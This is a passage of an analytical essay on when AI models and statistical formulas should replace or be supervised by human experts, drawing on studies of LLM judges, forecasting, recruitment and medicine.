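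Models also tend to agree with one another. *A Two-Phase Stability Study of LLM Judges and Bar Council Examiners* (2026) gave 15 Thai bar exam answers to three human examiners and 26 models. One examiner read the grading rules differently from the other two. Twenty-two models graded the contested answers in or near the majority's range, and none consistently reproduced the minority's reading. The majority may have been right, but a candidate with a good case for the other reading would be unlikely to gain by asking a second model.

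*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) found something similar with European human rights cases. Three models agreed with one another much more than three people did, but each model's scores correlated only 0.16 to 0.33 with the people's average. The researchers concluded that reliability is not validity. That is true in general, but the people's average was a poor standard for judging the models. The people agreed so little (0.09 on a scale where 1 is perfect) that even a flawless measure of what their scores had in common could have correlated only about 0.48 with their average.

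Kahneman's formula for error explains why shared mistakes matter:

average squared error = bias² + noise²

Bias is the average error, and noise is the spread of errors around that average. Suppose doctors overestimate a risk by 3 points on average, with noise of 10 points, while an AI model overestimates it by 6 points, with noise of 2.

| Who estimates | One estimate | Average of ten estimates |
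|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 9 + 100 = 109 | 9 + 10 = 19 |
| AI model | 36 + 4 = 40 | 36 + 0.4 = 36.4 |

The model is much better than one doctor but worse than the average of ten doctors whose noise is independent. Running the model ten times hardly helps, because each run has the same bias. To discover that bias, a hospital would need to compare the model's predictions with outcomes, because the model could give consistent predictions and still be biased.

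### Premise 4: delegated tasks are similar enough

Dawes, Faust and Meehl expected formulas to keep their advantage on unstudied tasks, but they meant predictions about people. Open-ended tasks often lack a fixed outcome, close precedents or prompt feedback.

A defender can reply that even an open-ended task consists partly of predictions, and that AI can do well at those. In the University of Michigan's *AI outperformed humans in a prediction tournament featuring technology ventures*, language models, 346 managers and three investors with MBA training compared pairs of ventures and predicted which would raise more money. The best person was right in about three of five comparisons and the best model in nearly four of five. Adding human judgments to the AI's made the forecasts worse.

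Building a company is among the most open-ended kinds of work, but the amount of money it raises is easy to measure. The result supports using a model to predict which venture will raise more, but not to decide what a company should be for. *Can AI Do Strategy?* predicts that organizations will delegate strategic work where performance is easiest to measure, rather than where the reasoning is deepest. Premise 4 is therefore true of only some parts of a delegated task, and success on the measurable parts is weak evidence about performance on the rest.

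### The opposite argument

Felin and Sako think people should keep the tasks where the conditions that favor formulas are missing. They accept that AI is better at well-defined, recurring problems with plenty of data, but say that for open-ended problems with sparse or disputed data, "relying on humans yields better results", because AI learns from the past, while people can reject the existing data, form a theory and run an experiment to produce new data.

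Felin and Sako's main example is Airbnb, whose founders persisted although investors and lodging experts dismissed the idea. But the people who misjudged Airbnb were also human, and the example leaves out founders who ignored the evidence and failed. They also cite a finding that disagreement among human judges predicts a startup's success. This shows that human opinions contain useful information, but anyone who uses the amount of disagreement to pick startups is using a formula. Their evidence on investors is more relevant. Venture capitalists who rely on data tend to back companies that resemble past successes and are less likely to achieve a major success.

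Felin and Sako's examples of AI failing at new problems are out of date. They describe language models that failed at simple letter puzzles and at a riddle about how many sisters a girl's brother has. By late 2026, AI had proved theorems that mathematicians had been unable to prove for more than a century.

In Fractal's *human decision making in the time of growing automation*, the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer similarly distinguishes stable situations, where AI succeeds, from unstable ones. Yet *Psychological AI* reports that in one unstable environment, the spread of flu, a simple algorithm that relied on the most recent data predicted substantially better than Google's big-data system, without needing a person to make the forecast.

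The opposite argument's larger flaw is that experts also need valid cues and feedback. Without feedback, nobody can fit a formula to outcomes, and experts have little chance to become skilled.

| | Recorded outcomes for many cases | No such record |
|---|---|---|
| **Experts have valid cues and good feedback** | Test both (weather forecasting) | Expert has the better claim (commanding at a fire) |
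| **Experts lack valid cues or good feedback** | Formula usually matches or wins (parole) | Unknown (reforming a national pension system) |

The opposite argument works only in the top right cell. Much open-ended work belongs in the bottom right, where an official's confidence is no better evidence than an AI agent's fluent plan. Either the official or the agent may be far better than the other, but we can't tell which from the prediction studies.

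In *Distilling Expert Judgment at Scale*, Goldfarb, Hall and colleagues (2026) use the same literature to argue that experts are irreplaceable in evaluating AI. They work at Forum AI, a company that turns experts' standards into automated graders. They suggest that important tasks in diagnosis, intelligence analysis and legal reasoning may meet Kahneman and Klein's conditions. However, Shanteau, whom they also cite, listed intelligence analysts and court judges among the poor performers.

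Their reading of Meehl is more persuasive. They take the studies to mean that expertise becomes most reliable when people turn it into explicit procedures, which fits the success of handmade scales and equal weights. A grader they built this way matched experts' ratings of news sources much better than an ordinary model did. But the test measured agreement with the experts' consensus, so it can't show that the consensus was right.

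### People as supervisors

Kahneman and Klein agree that an algorithm that replaces human judgment must remain under human supervision, although Klein distrusts formal methods more than Kahneman does. They warn that operators can become passive. This passivity, which psychologists call automation bias, makes good supervision hard to sustain.

Collins (2024), in *Human-AI collaboration*, discusses an experiment by Fabrizio Dell'Acqua that seems to show the same thing. Dell'Acqua had 181 recruiters, some with help from an AI tool, assess 44 job applications for mathematical ability, which a test had already measured. Collins calculated the accuracy figures from the results in Dell'Acqua's paper.

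| Recruiters' help | Accuracy of the AI alone | Accuracy of the recruiters |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 72.3% |
| Weaker AI | 75% | 75.4% |
| Better AI | 85% | 74.4% |

Recruiters with the better AI spent less time and effort on each application, which Dell'Acqua called falling asleep at the wheel. Collins replies that if they had been asleep, they would have been right 85 percent of the time. They must have overruled the AI on at least a tenth of the applications, usually wrongly. Collins cites the literature on statistical and human prediction and concludes that people should be removed from "simple prediction tasks like this". He doesn't extend the advice to other tasks, and he doubts that the difference between the two AI groups would appear again if the experiment were repeated.

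Collins's advice is compatible with Kahneman and Klein's, which is to have people monitor an algorithm's record rather than approve each case. An employer could let the AI assess every application while someone compares its recommendations with later results and suspends it if it gets worse. But this requires a record of results. When an agent pursues a loosely defined goal, the supervisor has to judge the quality of the work, and may be no better able to do that than the agent.

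In August 2026, Ezekiel Emanuel and three coauthors argued in *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?* that AI alone is likely to be better at cognitive medical tasks than physicians working with or without it. Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026) summarizes their evidence, which includes a review of 106 experiments. In that review, combining people with AI improved results where the people had been better, but produced worse results than the AI alone where the AI had been better.

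Most of the essay's medical evidence comes from simulated cases, as its authors acknowledge. In one comparison, the physicians had to work without colleagues, textbooks or the internet. Two authors have a financial interest, since Neal Khosla runs an AI health company and Vinod Khosla invests in it and in OpenAI.

In *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD*, Ranji objects that better performance on measurable steps doesn't always mean better care. In a trial at Kenyan clinics, an AI tool improved the documentation of diagnoses and treatment plans but had no effect on how often treatment failed. The choice of criterion matters here, as it did when health costs were used to measure health needs. But the tool only advised clinicians, so the trial doesn't test Emanuel's claim that AI would do better without them.

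Supervision may also get worse over time. Emanuel and his coauthors expect physicians who rely on AI to lose skill, and Recht warns that too many mechanical rules erode expertise. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) propose collecting people's judgments independently instead of asking them to accept or reject the AI's recommendation, and report that this improves accuracy. Making their own judgments also keeps people in practice.

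### Reasons other than accuracy

People may want a human involved even when an AI predicts better. In Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026), the American Medical Association defends the physician's role partly on the grounds of human connection and responsible stewardship of the technology. *The Consistency-Acceptability Divergence of LLMs in Judicial Decision-Making* (2025) cites a survey of more than 1,200 professionals in which 83 percent considered AI legal advice inappropriate. The survey doesn't show that the advice is bad, and accuracy figures might not change the respondents' minds.

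Accountability is another such reason. Goldfarb and colleagues argue that AI companies can't credibly evaluate their own products, just as a company can't audit its own accounts. Their argument supports independent evaluation, and it would hold even if the company's own evaluation were correct. In their method, experts set the standards and software then does most of the grading.

In government, accountability usually means that someone has to explain a decision, hear an appeal and face consequences for getting it wrong. An official can do this without predicting better than a formula. But accuracy may suffer if the official also changes individual decisions. In Collins's figures, the recruiters' involvement added about one error in every ten applications. An agency can avoid some of these errors by making officials answerable for the goal, the cutoff and the decision to keep using the system,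 and letting them change individual results only on appeal.

An official who signs hundreds of recommendations a day without time to read them provides little accuracy or accountability. Someone facing prison may still want a judge to hear the case, even knowing that judges are inconsistent. As Recht says, the people affected by a decision care more about what happens to them than about the average outcome.
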